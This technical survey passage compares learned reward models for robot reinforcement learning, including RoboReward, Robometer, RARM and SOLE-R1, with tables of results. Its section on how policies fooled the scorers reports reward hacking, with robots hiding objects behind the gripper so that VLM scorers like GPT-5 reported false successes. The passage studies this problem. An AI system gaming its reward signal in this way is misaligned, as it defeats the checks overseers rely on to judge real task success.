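On four real tasks, Qin and colleagues measured how often a model scored the moments before a mistake above the retry. The rate was 0.74 for ReTVL and 0.09 for Robometer, a later model that also uses rewinding and comes from a team overlapping with ReWiND's. Robometer did poorly even though its scores rose almost perfectly with time in successes without mistakes. This is the clearest evidence that rewinding doesn't ensure sensitivity to real mistakes, though ReTVL had the advantage of 30 annotated recordings of each task. A fairer comparison is with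 a model trained for the same tasks to predict the number of steps left until success, which had a rate of 0.30.

The form of the target also mattered. When the researchers replaced the comparisons with numerical targets that dipped around each retry, the result fell from 0.74 to 0.49. ReWiND also uses numerical targets, so training it on real mistakes might not be enough to fix it unless the loss changed too.

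Qin and colleagues then used the scores to give less weight to the bad parts of demonstrations in behaviour cloning. With 20 trials per task, average success rose from 41% with equal weights to 80%. Success at opening a drawer rose from 10% to 60%. They have not yet used the scores for RL. The method also assumes that retrying helps, which is not always true.

More data of this kind is becoming available. For *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (2026), Wang, Niu and colleagues collected 3,156 real recordings, 263 of which include a mistake marked frame by frame. Every recording ends in success, however, so the dataset contains recoveries but no final failures.

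### Simulated failures

A simulator can produce drops and collisions without breaking anything. *DenseReward* (Fang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) divides picking up and placing an object into five phases: reach, grasp, lift, move and place. It then disturbs a chosen phase. Shifting the grasp target makes the gripper miss the object, random rotations during the move shake the object loose, and switching off collision avoidance drives the arm into the table. The target score rises until the accident, then declines, and rises again if the arm recovers.

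The training and test data contain about 27,000 recordings, including some of real robots. On the test recordings, the model's average error was 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training without failures raised this to 0.131. Even with failures in training, the error on real recordings was 0.259. Liang and colleagues warn that models trained on simulated failures inherit the simulator's appearance, physics and list of failure types. DenseReward's list has no wrong-object failure, so it doesn't cover an arm that neatly picks up the wrong cup.

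On a real robot arm, adding DenseReward to an existing RL method raised success from 60% to 80% at stacking cups and from 40% to 70% at putting a ball in a basket. Each task had ten trials, so these gains are two and three extra successes and could be due to chance.

### Withholding the reward when unsure

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) observed in *RARM* that when a robot is failing, its video often stops resembling any part of a successful attempt, rather than appearing to move backwards through the task. Their reward model therefore doesn't have to recognise failures, as long as it can detect when the video no longer matches.

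RARM compares the robot's last five frames with every short clip of one successful demonstration, and uses the position of the best match to estimate progress. The robot gets a reward of 1 only if the match is strong enough and the estimate exceeds its previous best. Suppose the best so far is 0.4 and the arm drops a cup. The closest clip might now be at 0.7, but if the match is weak, the estimate stays at 0.4 and the reward is 0. The robot isn't penalized for the drop, but it gets no more reward until it strongly matches a clip past 0.4.

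In one pair of cloth-folding attempts, the failed attempt earned half as much as the successful one. Without the confidence test, it earned almost twice as much. Yang and colleagues also compared rewards on real arms, with 90 practice attempts and 30 test trials per task:

| Task | Success signal only | Robometer | RARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 23 | 20 | 29 |
| Pick up an eraser | 20 | 20 | 25 |
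| Hand an object from one arm to the other | 14 | 5 | 23 |
| Fold clothes | 7 | 9 | 25 |

The lead on folding clothes is too large to be due to chance. On the hand-over task, Robometer's detailed score did worse than a plain success signal, so using an unreliable progress reward can be worse than using no progress reward.

RARM keeps the idea behind rewinding by training on reversed clips as examples of what does not match. But it needs a demonstration for each new task, whereas ReWiND's main attraction is that it needs only a sentence. RARM also has trouble with repetitive tasks, in which the same scene appears at several levels of progress.

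## Reward models for many robots and tasks: RoboReward and Robometer

ReWiND's reward model needs a few demonstrations from the robot's own workspace, and RARM needs one for each new task. RoboReward and Robometer, built by two teams in 2026, can score attempts at new tasks in new rooms without new recordings. Both start from Qwen3-VL and train on videos of many kinds of robot. RoboReward, which grades whole attempts, learns about failure mainly from altered versions of successful recordings. Robometer, which scores every frame, also learns by comparing real failed attempts with successful ones.

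### RoboReward's grade from 1 to 5

Before building RoboReward, which they released in January 2026, Lee and colleagues tested in simulation what kind of reward a VLM should predict. They trained a VLM to predict three kinds for three robot-arm tasks: success or failure, progress between 0 and 1, and progress rounded to five levels. They then used each kind to improve a cloned policy by RL. Both progress rewards worked almost as well as the simulator's success signal, but the learned success reward did clearly worse. This may be because its mistakes are larger. If an attempt falls just short, a wrong success reward is off by its whole range, while a wrong progress reward may be off by only one level.

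The researchers chose five levels because people can apply them more consistently than a continuous scale:

| Grade | Final state |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing relevant to the task has changed |
| 2 | There is a small change, but not enough |
| 3 | There is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are unmet |
| 4 | One minor requirement is unmet |
| 5 | Every requirement is met |

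The score depends only on the final state, so an arm that bumps into the cabinet on its way to the middle drawer can still get a 5.

### Making failures from successful videos

Most of RoboReward's training videos come from Open X-Embodiment, which contains only demonstrations, so these videos all start with a grade of 5. About a sixth of the training examples come from RoboArena, a collection of tests in which people ran robot policies and scored the results. RoboArena contains real failures, but only on one type of robot arm.

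Lee and colleagues turned the demonstrations into failures in two ways. The first keeps the video and changes the instruction:

1. GPT-5 mini describes the video from one frame per second.
2. It plans four other instructions, for which the same video would deserve grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4.
3. A small language model writes out each instruction.
4. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and grades against the video, and the system discards any that don't fit.

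For example, a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot deserves a score of 1 if the instruction was to clean the pot. If the instruction was to put the pepper on a shelf, the video deserves partial credit because the robot did move the pepper. ReWiND also pairs videos with wrong instructions, but it picks the instructions at random and always sets the progress to zero. RoboReward's wrong instructions can be nearly right, so the model has to use their details to score the video correctly.

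The second method keeps the instruction and cuts the video short at an early, middle or late point. A video that stops as the gripper reaches the drawer handle might get a score of 2. The shortened videos show competent movements that stop too soon, and the videos with new instructions show competent work on a different task from the one described, so neither method shows a robot making a mistake.

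The prompts may also have excluded some wrong-object failures. For grades 3 and 4, the planning prompt forbids switching to a different object, such as from a cabinet to its upper door. The checking prompt lists handling the wrong object as a reason for a grade of 1, but it also requires GPT-5 mini to reject an example if the instruction names a different main object from the one in the video. If applied strictly, that second rule would remove the examples that teach a model to give a low grade for opening the wrong drawer.

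### How accurate the grades are

The finished dataset has 45,072 training examples. Lee and colleagues trained two versions of RoboReward on them, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They also built a test set, RoboRewardBench, from 2,831 examples with different task descriptions, and a person checked each grade. The table shows the average distance between a model's grade and the correct one for 8 of the 22 models they tested.

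| Model | Average over all sources | RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |

RoboReward 8B had the smallest average error, although Google and OpenAI have since released newer models. GPT-5 mini came second, but this may overstate its ability because it helped create and check many of the test grades. On RoboArena, where people gave the scores, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than a Qwen3-VL 8B model that had no extra training.

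Accuracy also varied a lot between sources. RoboReward 8B was off by 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place recordings but by 1.39 on a set showing two arms handling a towel. An average error is therefore a poor guide to how well the model will work on a particular robot.

To measure the effect of the artificial failures, the researchers trained the 4B model without them:

| Training data | Average over all sources | RoboArena only |
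|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| No shortened videos | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| No artificial failures | 1.450 | 0.797 |

When trained without artificial failures, the model did worse than Qwen3-VL 4B did before this training, probably because it had learned that most robot videos should be scored 5. But adding artificial failures made almost no difference on RoboArena, the part of the test with real failures, possibly in part because RoboArena's own training examples had already taught the model most of what it needed for that robot. The improvement elsewhere came largely on examples made by the same methods as the training data, so it doesn't show that artificial failures help a model recognise real ones.

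### RoboReward on a real robot

Lee and colleagues then used RoboReward 8B to train a robot arm on two tasks in new settings. The arm started with a diffusion policy. Their RL method, DSRL, leaves this policy unchanged and learns which random noise to feed into it. Each attempt earned a single reward at the end, from RoboReward, from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 (a Google model trained for robotics) or from a person who marked it as a success or failure. After 6,000 steps of practice, the researchers tested each policy 20 times:

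| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No RL | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward's lead over Gemini is large. Its gap to the human reward is five successes on one task and two on the other, which could be due to chance. This ranking of RoboReward above Gemini matches the benchmark, where RoboReward made smaller errors. In the earlier simulations, the correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's success was 0.83.

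Gemini's errors included giving a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer shut and a 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers asked Gemini to describe the first video, it correctly identified the objects but described a firm grip and a pull that the video didn't show. They suggest that the model filled in what usually happens when a robot reaches for a handle.

### Robometer's million recordings

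Liang and colleagues presented Robometer at the Robotics: Science and Systems conference in July 2026. They wanted to use failed attempts that have no progress labels. Progress in a failed attempt, unlike in a successful one, may rise and fall several times, so someone would have to label it frame by frame.

Robometer's dataset, RBM-1M, has 1,059,370 recordings from people and 21 kinds of robot. The total counts some attempts more than once because it includes different camera views and short sections of longer recordings. About 140,000 recordings come from collections that mix successes and failures, and nearly three quarters of these are simulated. The dataset includes all of RoboReward's training examples, so the two models are not independent.

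The end of a recording often doesn't mark when the task was finished, since operators may keep recording while the arm returns to its starting position. Liang and colleagues therefore watched ten recordings from each source, estimated when the task usually ended, and set progress to 1 from that point on. When a source's endings varied too much, as in the human kitchen videos, they used its recordings only for comparisons.

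### Three outputs and one loss

During training, Robometer sees an instruction and two attempts, each reduced to eight frames. For every frame of the first attempt, it estimates progress and the probability that the task is done. These estimates use only the frames up to that point, so they can also serve as rewards during practice. After seeing both attempts, the model estimates which one does the task better. The loss adds up the errors in the three outputs:

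L = L_pref + L_prog + L_succ

- L_pref = −log P(the better attempt)
- L_prog = −(1/8) Σₜ Σᵢ wₜᵢ log qₜᵢ
- L_succ = −average of [ sₜ log ŝₜ + (1 − sₜ) log(1 − ŝₜ) ]

Robometer spreads progress over ten bins, much as TimeRewarder does with time. For frame t and bin i, wₜᵢ is the correct weight and qₜᵢ is the model's estimate. The success label sₜ is 1 once the task is done and 0 before, and ŝₜ is the model's estimated probability of success. The full version of L_succ gives extra weight to frames where the task is done, because there are fewer of them.

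Suppose the instruction is "open the middle drawer". In attempt A, the arm opens it. In attempt B, which nobody has labelled for progress, the gripper slips off the handle and the drawer stays shut.

| Term | What A teaches | What B teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Progress | The score should rise from 1/8 to 1 | Nothing |
| Success | Early frames are unfinished and the last is finished | Nothing |
| Preference | A is better than B | B is worse than A |

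Halfway through A, at frame 4, the correct progress is 0.5, which puts half the weight on each of the two middle bins. If the model gives each of those bins 0.5, the progress loss for that frame is 0.69, the lowest possible. If it gives each only 0.1, the loss is 2.3. For the last frame, a success probability of 0.7 adds 0.36 to the loss before any reweighting. If the model gives A a 60% chance of being better than B, the preference loss is 0.51. At 90%, it is 0.11.

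If B comes first, only the preference term applies. The model can still learn from B because all three outputs share one network. To tell A from B, the network has to detect something like a gripper slipping off a handle, and the progress output can then use that information. However, the loss doesn't directly require B's progress score to be low.

The usual alternative is to score each attempt separately and compare the scores with the Bradley–Terry formula. When Liang and colleagues tried this, Robometer became much worse at ranking attempts. They think the model compares attempts more accurately when it processes both videos together.

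Two other kinds of pair don't require real failures. One combines a successful video with a rewound version of itself, as in ReWiND. The other combines videos of two different tasks with the instruction for only one of them, and sets progress to zero throughout the other video. For example, a video of an arm opening the upper drawer could teach the model that this is no progress when the instruction is to open the middle drawer. In half of these pairs, both videos come from the same source, so the model can't always tell which one matches the instruction by recognising the room.

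### What the comparisons add

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on new recordings from three universities, including robots that were not in its training data. They measured how closely its scores followed the order of frames in successful videos and how well its final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. The ranking measure is the share of pairs of attempts in the right order minus the share in the wrong order, so the highest possible value is 1.

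| Model | Follows frame order | Ranks attempts |
|---|---|---|
| TOPReward | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Robo-Dopamine 8B | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Robometer, trained only on RoboReward's data | 0.93 | 0.55 |
| Robometer | 0.94 | 0.64 |

Robometer's training method improved the ranking even with RoboReward's data, and the larger dataset improved it further. Some of the comparisons put the other models at a disadvantage. RoboReward often gives two attempts the same grade, and ties add nothing to its score on the ranking measure. Robo-Dopamine normally uses a picture of the goal, which it didn't have here. In tests by its own developers on different recordings, TOPReward followed frame order slightly better than Robometer did.

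The clearest evidence for the comparisons comes from removing parts of Robometer's training:

| Training | Follows frame order | Ranks attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Progress labels only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| With comparisons, but no real failures | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| With comparisons and real failures | 0.94 | 0.64 |

All three versions follow frame order about equally well, but the last ranks attempts twice as well as the first. A benchmark that used only successful videos would have missed this improvement. Most of the improvement came from rewound videos and videos of other tasks, before the model was trained on any real failures. In a separate test, removing the rewound videos did more harm than removing either of the other kinds of pair. Rewinding is therefore useful for a general model, though ReTVL's tests showed that it doesn't ensure the model detects a real mistake.

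The researchers also used simplified versions of Robometer to train simulated arms to close a drawer and a microwave. The version with comparisons and failures taught both tasks fastest. The arms needed a quarter to half as much practice as with a plain success signal.

### How false positives misled the robot

In the main real-robot test, an arm had to take a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on a cluttered table. It started with π₀, a VLA policy that succeeded 20% of the time, and practised with DSRL for 10,000 steps, or about 45 minutes. The reward model provided both the rewards and the success detection, so a person only had to put the objects back.

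The success rate rose to 85% with Robometer and 55% with RoboReward 4B. During practice, 45 of RoboReward's 51 success labels were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were right. RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the arm had moved something other than the bowl.

A false positive did more damage here than a single wrong grade because it also ended the attempt. At each step before success, the robot received the model's progress score minus 1. If the score stays at 0.3, an attempt that runs for the full 240 steps receives a total reward of 240 × (−0.7) = −168, without discounting. If the model wrongly detects success at step 60, the total is only about −40. RL would therefore favour moving the wrong object over continuing to search for the bowl.

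In a second test, the arm had to put a toy corn cob in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer raised success from 20% to 70%, but RoboReward brought no improvement. RoboReward often gave a score of 5 when the corn landed near the pot, which moved the robot on to the second stage too early. The trained policy then dropped the corn in various parts of the dish rack.

These results show that false positives can seriously mislead a robot, but they don't measure how well RoboReward works when used as its designers intended. Lee and colleagues used the larger 8B model and asked for one grade at the end of each attempt. Liang and colleagues used the 4B model, which had ranked attempts slightly better in their tests, and also used it to detect success during each attempt. Repeated checks give a model more chances to be wrong. If each of 30 checks had an independent 2% chance of a false 5, the model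 would wrongly end about 45% of failed attempts.

### One final grade or a score for every frame

A final grade is easier to label than a score for each frame, and it requires only one run of the model per attempt. The robot also can't collect extra reward by waiting at a high score. But the grade doesn't show which movements helped. If an arm grips the drawer handle and then slips off, a final grade of 1 treats the successful grip like every other step. Accurate scores for each frame would let the algorithm keep the grip and change what followed.

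This extra detail helps only if it is accurate, as Robometer's poor result on RARM's hand-over task showed. Robometer also has a separate success output, because scoring every frame doesn't remove the need to judge whether the task is done.

Detailed scores can be especially useful in offline RL, where the robot can't make new attempts during training. Liang and colleagues trained a small arm on a fixed set of recordings of successful and failed attempts, including 30 successes and 45 failures at putting bread in an oven. On this task and one with a bowl and a plate, the average success rate with Robometer was 2.4 times that of the best alternative, either RoboReward or a reward for success alone.

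Robometer worked best with a discount factor of 0.9. At that setting, a success reward 50 steps away is worth only about 0.5% of its full value, so a reward that comes only at the end can hardly guide the early movements. A progress score gives some guidance from the start, which lets the algorithm rely less on its often inaccurate estimates of the distant future.

### Choosing data and detecting failures

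A reward model can also select recordings for a robot to copy. Liang and colleagues recorded a two-armed robot doing five tasks in random order and cut the video into 615 unlabelled clips. For each instruction, they used Robometer to pick the best 100 clips, then fine-tuned a VLA policy on them by behaviour cloning. On two tasks, stirring a pot and opening a red drawer, these policies succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on clips chosen by the best alternative method.

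In a smaller test with known outcomes, each model's scores were used to search for five recordings of a pencil case being unzipped. Robometer's progress score turned up three successes and two partial successes, while RoboReward's scores turned up two failures and three recordings of other tasks. The method selected clips whose scores rose steadily, which again suits Robometer better than RoboReward, which was trained to grade whole attempts.

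The gap was smaller when the researchers used the models to detect failures in 100 attempts by another arm. Averaged over seven tasks, Robometer caught 77% of failures and recognized 70% of successes, compared with 69% and 63% for RoboReward 4B. Robometer can't detect contact forces or a weak grip until their effects are visible. Liang and colleagues also warn that it may miss rare failures unlike those in its training data.

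Further training helps when accuracy on one kind of robot or task matters most. On a collection of robot failures and corrections, fine-tuning raised Robometer's ranking score from 0.44 to 0.80. Qwen3-VL, the original VLM, reached only 0.10 with the same fine-tuning, so Robometer's general training had made it a much better starting point.

### Large Reward Models: separate models for separate questions

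*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) trained three separate reward models from Qwen3-VL 8B. The first compares two moments in an attempt and gives +1 if the later one is closer to the goal and −1 if it isn't. The second estimates progress in steps of 0.1, and the third decides whether the task is done. Their labels come from the timing of frames in demonstrations, without failed attempts or comparisons between attempts.

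Training helped the progress model most, though its estimates were still rough. They fell within 0.2 of the label 51% of the time, compared with 42% for the original VLM. The completion model's accuracy rose only from 69.2% to 69.4%.

Wu and colleagues then used the models to improve a VLA policy in simulation. For all the learned rewards in the table, a model scored the scene every ten steps, and the robot received the same reward in between.

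| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No RL | 55.6% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| Sum of the three new models | 55.3% |
| Comparison model | 56.6% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |

Even the simulator's reward added only five percentage points, so good reward models could differ only slightly on this test. Wu and colleagues also trained only one policy with each reward. The progress model's lead over Robometer is therefore weak evidence that it is better. RoboReward was again scoring unfinished attempts.

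The low result for the sum shows that adding rewards together can work poorly. The comparison model's output ranges from −1 to 1 and the other two range from 0 to 1, so the sum gives the comparison a larger range. It also mixes a measure of change with two measures of state. Robometer instead trains its three outputs together in one network, and this helped. Without the success output, its ranking score fell from 0.64 to 0.60.

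Speed also matters when choosing a reward model. The progress and completion models took less than half a second per answer, but the comparison model took about seven seconds because it wrote an explanation first. That delay would make the comparison model impractical for giving frequent rewards while a real robot practices.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress model only to choose and weight recordings for behaviour cloning. They collected 60 attempts per task, repeated the best ones in the training data, cut others off soon after their highest score and discarded the worst. Each policy then had 60 test trials:

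| Task | Original policy | Data scored by Qwen3-VL | Data scored by the progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a toy giraffe in a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Stack a can on a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Open a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pull a tissue from a box | 5 | 57 | 53 |

The trained progress model led to more successes on every task, although the gains on the can and drawer tasks could be due to chance. The untrained VLM worked slightly better on the tissue task but made the drawer policy much worse. A general model's success on one task is therefore a poor reason to trust its scores on another, even when the robot only copies selected recordings instead of practising to raise the score.

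## Learning with a reasoning model as the only reward: SOLE-R1

In SOLE-R1, a robot starts from random movements and learns without demonstrations or success labels. Its only reward is a progress score from a vision-language model (VLM), which describes in words what has changed before giving the score. RoboReward and Robometer, by contrast, improved policies that already succeeded in 5% to 20% of their attempts.

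### Why errors matter more when success is rare

Suppose a scorer accepts every successful attempt and 5% of failed ones. The share of accepted attempts that are real successes then depends on how often the robot succeeds. The table shows the result for 10,000 attempts.

| Robot's success rate | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Share of accepted attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
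| 50% | 5,000 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 450 | 69% |
| 1% | 100 | 495 | 17% |
| 0% | 0 | 500 | 0% |

The scorer has the same error rates in every row, but a beginner gets much worse guidance from it than a competent robot does.

The effect on learning depends on which failures the scorer accepts. In the simplest form of RL, the policy repeatedly clones its accepted attempts. If it starts at 1% success and the scorer accepts a random 5% of failures, the success rate rises to 17%, then 80%, then 99%, because a failure accepted in one round is usually rejected in the next. But if that 5% is always the same failure, such as a gripper blocking the camera's view of a shut drawer, the scorer accepts it every time. Cloning then preserves that failure along with the real successes, and the success rate stays at 17%.

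Learning from scratch is hard for other reasons too. An arm moving at random reaches many states that no demonstrator recorded, so the reward model has to score unfamiliar images. It also has to reward partial progress, because a robot that never succeeds learns nothing from a signal that only marks success, even if that signal is correct.

### How SOLE-R1 scores an attempt

Schroeder and colleagues built SOLE-R1 from Qwen3-VL 8B. At each step, the model receives the written goal, the first frame, some recent frames and its own previous score. It writes briefly about what has changed, whether the change helps and what remains to be done. It then gives a whole-number score from −100 to 100, where 0 is the starting point and 100 is a finished task. In one example, it writes that the gripper is near a red button but hasn't begun to press it, so progress stays at 40.

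The model could carry a mistake forward by using the previous score, so training leaves that score out 30% of the time to make the model judge progress from the images alone.

The robot's reward at each step is

r = ψ × clip(p, −c, c)

where p is the progress score, ψ sets the scale, and the clip function keeps p between −c and c. This pays for the level of progress, which can encourage stalling if an attempt ends on success. But here there is no success signal to end it. On the real arm, an attempt lasts 20 steps. With ψ = 0.01 and c = 100, an arm that gains 10 points per step and then holds the finished state collects 5.5 + 10 = 15.5. An arm that stops at 80 points collects 3.6 + 9.6 = 13.2. Schroeder and colleagues also tried paying for changes in progress, but found that paying for the level was enough.

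### Training the scorer

The training data include 1.2 million written explanations for moments in about 41,000 robot videos. Some of the videos come from Open X-Embodiment and show real robots, and the rest come from RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen.

In simulation, the researchers inserted random actions into demonstrations, so an arm might lose its grip halfway through a task. Some attempts ended after the random actions, and others returned to the demonstrated path. The drawer examples are divided equally among five stages, from failing to approach the drawer to finishing the movement.

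The simulator's measurements provide the progress labels. At each step, the system computes a remaining distance y and rescales it:

- y = (1 − β) × (distance from gripper to object) + β × (distance from object to goal)
- progress = (max y − y) / (max y − min y)

The weight β varies by task. Suppose β is 0.5, the gripper starts 40 cm from the handle, and the drawer has to move 20 cm. Then y starts at 30, falls to 10 when the gripper reaches the handle (67% progress), and falls to 5 when the drawer is half open (83%). For failed attempts, the maximum and minimum presumably come from the original demonstration, since otherwise the best moment of any failure would count as 100%.

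A template turns the same measurements into sentences, such as a statement that the gripper has moved closer while the object has stayed still. Other VLMs then reword these sentences.

Real videos have no such measurements, so the researchers used the fraction of the video that had passed as the label. They reversed short sections to imitate lost progress, much as ReWiND does. They then gave a VLM the frames and the label, and it wrote an explanation to match the label. In both kinds of video, the label came before the explanation, so SOLE-R1 could learn to write a plausible explanation for a wrong score.

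In the first of two training stages, the model learns to reproduce the explanations and scores. It also learns to answer general questions about spatial relations, differences between pictures, and robot tasks. The score is only a small part of each response, so this stage gives little weight to the score's accuracy.

The second stage uses RL on the scorer itself. For each example, the model writes eight responses. Each response earns up to 0.5 for the correct format and up to 1.5 for an accurate score:

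accuracy reward = 1.5 × e^(−|error|/τ)

The constant τ sets how quickly the reward falls as the error grows. Training makes responses that score above their group's average more likely. Robots succeeded more often with the final model than with a version trained only through the first stage.

### What the robot starts with

The policy starts with random parameters and an empty memory. It receives images from a wrist camera and an external camera, and measurements of the arm's own position, but no depth or object positions. After each attempt, SOLE-R1 scores the frames, and the RL algorithm DrQ-v2 trains the policy on the stored images, actions and rewards. Success tests serve only to measure the results.

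SOLE-R1 still relies on demonstrations indirectly, because it learned from videos of them. The videos include many examples of arms opening and closing drawers, so a drawer task in the tests might have a new cabinet, camera view or robot, but the basic movement was not new. Other test tasks, such as sliding a puck into a net, differed more from the training tasks.

The researchers also made exploration easier on the real arm. They restricted the gripper to a box at most 20 cm on each side, fixed its angle and allowed it only to open or close fully. A single action could move the gripper across the box, so even random movements would often reach the objects. A person reset the scene between attempts. The arm took about 1,500 actions an hour, which allowed roughly 150 attempts within the two-hour limit.

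### What the robots learned

Schroeder and colleagues tested 40 tasks, 34 in simulation and six on a real arm. The real tasks were picking up a can, touching a strawberry among other objects, pushing a can to a cube, inserting a pipe, opening a drawer, and closing a drawer.

Robots trained with SOLE-R1's reward reached at least 50% success on 24 of the 40 tasks, compared with seven for GPT-5 and five for Google's Gemini models. Specialised reward models, including TOPReward, Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND, led to almost no success outside the simulated Meta-World tasks. Even in Meta-World, robots trained with Robometer, RoboReward and ReWiND exceeded 40% success on only four tasks, even though ReWiND had already trained on demonstrations from that simulator.

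These success rates are a fairly good guide to reward quality because every reward model trained the same kind of policy with the same algorithm. GPT-5 and Gemini received fewer frames and only the external camera view, but this setup worked best for them on ten simple tasks.

The success rates are generous because an attempt counted if it met the condition at any moment, so a robot that lifted a can and immediately dropped it had succeeded. The real-robot results also come from a single training run per task. Still, the large gap between 24 tasks and seven is strong evidence that a robot can learn some tasks from a learned score alone.

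### How policies fooled the scorers

To find out why robots failed, the researchers compared the highest progress score in each attempt with the highest true reward. A high score with a low true reward indicates reward hacking. If both are low, the scorer probably rated the failure correctly but gave the robot too little guidance.

Most failures with GPT-5 or Gemini as the reward model came from reward hacking. GPT-5 gave one failed attempt a score of 100% after describing a cabinet drawer as fully open. Gemini Robotics-ER also gave a failed attempt 100%, after describing a container being lifted into the air. Robots learned to create views that led to such mistakes, for example by hiding an object behind the gripper.

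SOLE-R1's failures were more often due to weak guidance. Some robots hovered near an object or kept tapping a handle while their scores stayed low. The researchers reviewed 100 attempts by hand and sorted the failures by their main cause:

| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Couldn't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
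| Gave credit because the scene looked close to the goal | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Described a success that had not happened | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

The 100 attempts were split among all the methods, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the difference in false successes is large and is consistent with the comparison of scores with true rewards.

Training SOLE-R1 without the written explanations made its scores flatter and noisier, and robots learned less. Training it without the simulated failures substantially increased reward hacking, even though the training still included reversed videos. Robots could then raise their scores by hovering near an object or lining it up with its target. This supports the objection that reversed videos of successes can't replace failures in which something goes wrong.

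Reward hacking also increased when the researchers removed the general questions about space and change. SOLE-R1 became more sensitive to the camera view and the scene's appearance, so a robot could more easily produce images that looked like success.

A policy can still exploit SOLE-R1's rewards, and Schroeder and colleagues say that a physical robot needs separate safety limits and monitoring. SOLE-R1 also helped much less on a long task in a cluttered scene with an ambiguous instruction. Training a pretrained VLA policy on that task with SOLE-R1's rewards raised success from 2% to a median of 12%, while a reward for success alone brought no improvement.

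### Starting from a policy that sometimes works

Two other systems learn rewards that guide a robot during an attempt, but they start with a policy trained on demonstrations. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLAC, which scores the change between two images. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents eVTA₀, which estimates the probability that an attempt will succeed.

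| | SOLE-R1 | VLAC | eVTA₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | Random | Trained on nearly 100 demonstrations | VLA policy fine-tuned on 20 or 60 demonstrations per real task |
| Success labels for the robot's attempts | None | None, as the model detects success | One per attempt |
| Main data for the reward model | Demonstration videos and artificial failures | Videos of people and robots | Successful and failed attempts by a trained policy |

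VLAC's training data include more than 3,000 hours of human video and 1,200 hours of public robot recordings. Like TimeRewarder, VLAC learns from pairs of frames in either order, but it measures the gap against the time left after the first frame. For frames i and i + Δt of a video with T frames, the target is

change in progress = Δt / (T − i)

In a 100-frame video, moving from frame 20 to frame 60 gives 40/80 = 0.5, or half of the remaining task. A separate output estimates whether the task is done. To train it, the researchers label frames in the first 80% of a video as unfinished and those in the last 5% as finished. They leave out the frames in between because they don't know exactly when each task ended.

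On four real tasks, VLAC raised success from about 30% to 90% within 200 attempts. People could speed up learning by adding demonstrations or starting the robot from positions where it often failed, and some policies then reached 100%. Zhai and colleagues found that, without such help, a policy that went too long without success quickly got worse and rarely recovered.

VLAC was also one of the reward models in the SOLE-R1 comparison, where robots starting from random movements learned almost nothing from it. The tasks and robots differed, but the contrast fits the earlier arithmetic. When 30% of attempts succeed and a scorer has a 5% false-positive rate, about 90% of the attempts it accepts are real successes.

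"Demonstration-free" in the title of the eVTA₀ paper applies only to the reward model. To train eVTA₀, Wu and colleagues record a policy's attempts and label each one as a success or failure. The target for the last frame is this label. For each earlier frame, the target is the model's own estimate one step later, so information about the result gradually spreads to earlier frames.

This works because a correct success probability must equal the average of the success probabilities that may follow it, weighted by their likelihood. Suppose an arm has just gripped the drawer handle and has a 75% chance of keeping its grip. If it does, it succeeds 80% of the time, and if it slips, it always fails. The probability of success at the moment of gripping is therefore 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6.

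One could instead use the final result as the target for every frame. The correct estimates would be the same in theory, but in tests on simulated tasks, this version's estimates tracked the order of frames in demonstrations much less closely, with a correlation of 0.37 instead of 0.84. It estimated the final result slightly more accurately.

As in Robometer's real-robot test, the robot's reward is the model's estimate minus 1. The estimate is also a value function, because it depends on how well the current policy will perform from that point on. Wu and colleagues therefore update eVTA₀ with new attempts as the policy improves.

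They tested this on two real tasks, with 50 attempts in each of two training rounds and 50 test trials for each policy:

| Task | Starting policy | eVTA₀ trained once on all 100 attempts | eVTA₀ updated between rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a carrot from a moving conveyor onto a plate | 32 | 36 | 42 |
| Put one shuttlecock onto another | 30 | 39 | 43 |

The improvement over the starting policy is fairly clear, but the benefit of updating the reward model could be due to chance.

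eVTA₀ could not replace SOLE-R1 for a robot that never succeeds. Every attempt would have a failure label, so the correct probability would be 0 at every frame and the reward would always be −1.

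## Combining imitation with a learned score: π*0.6

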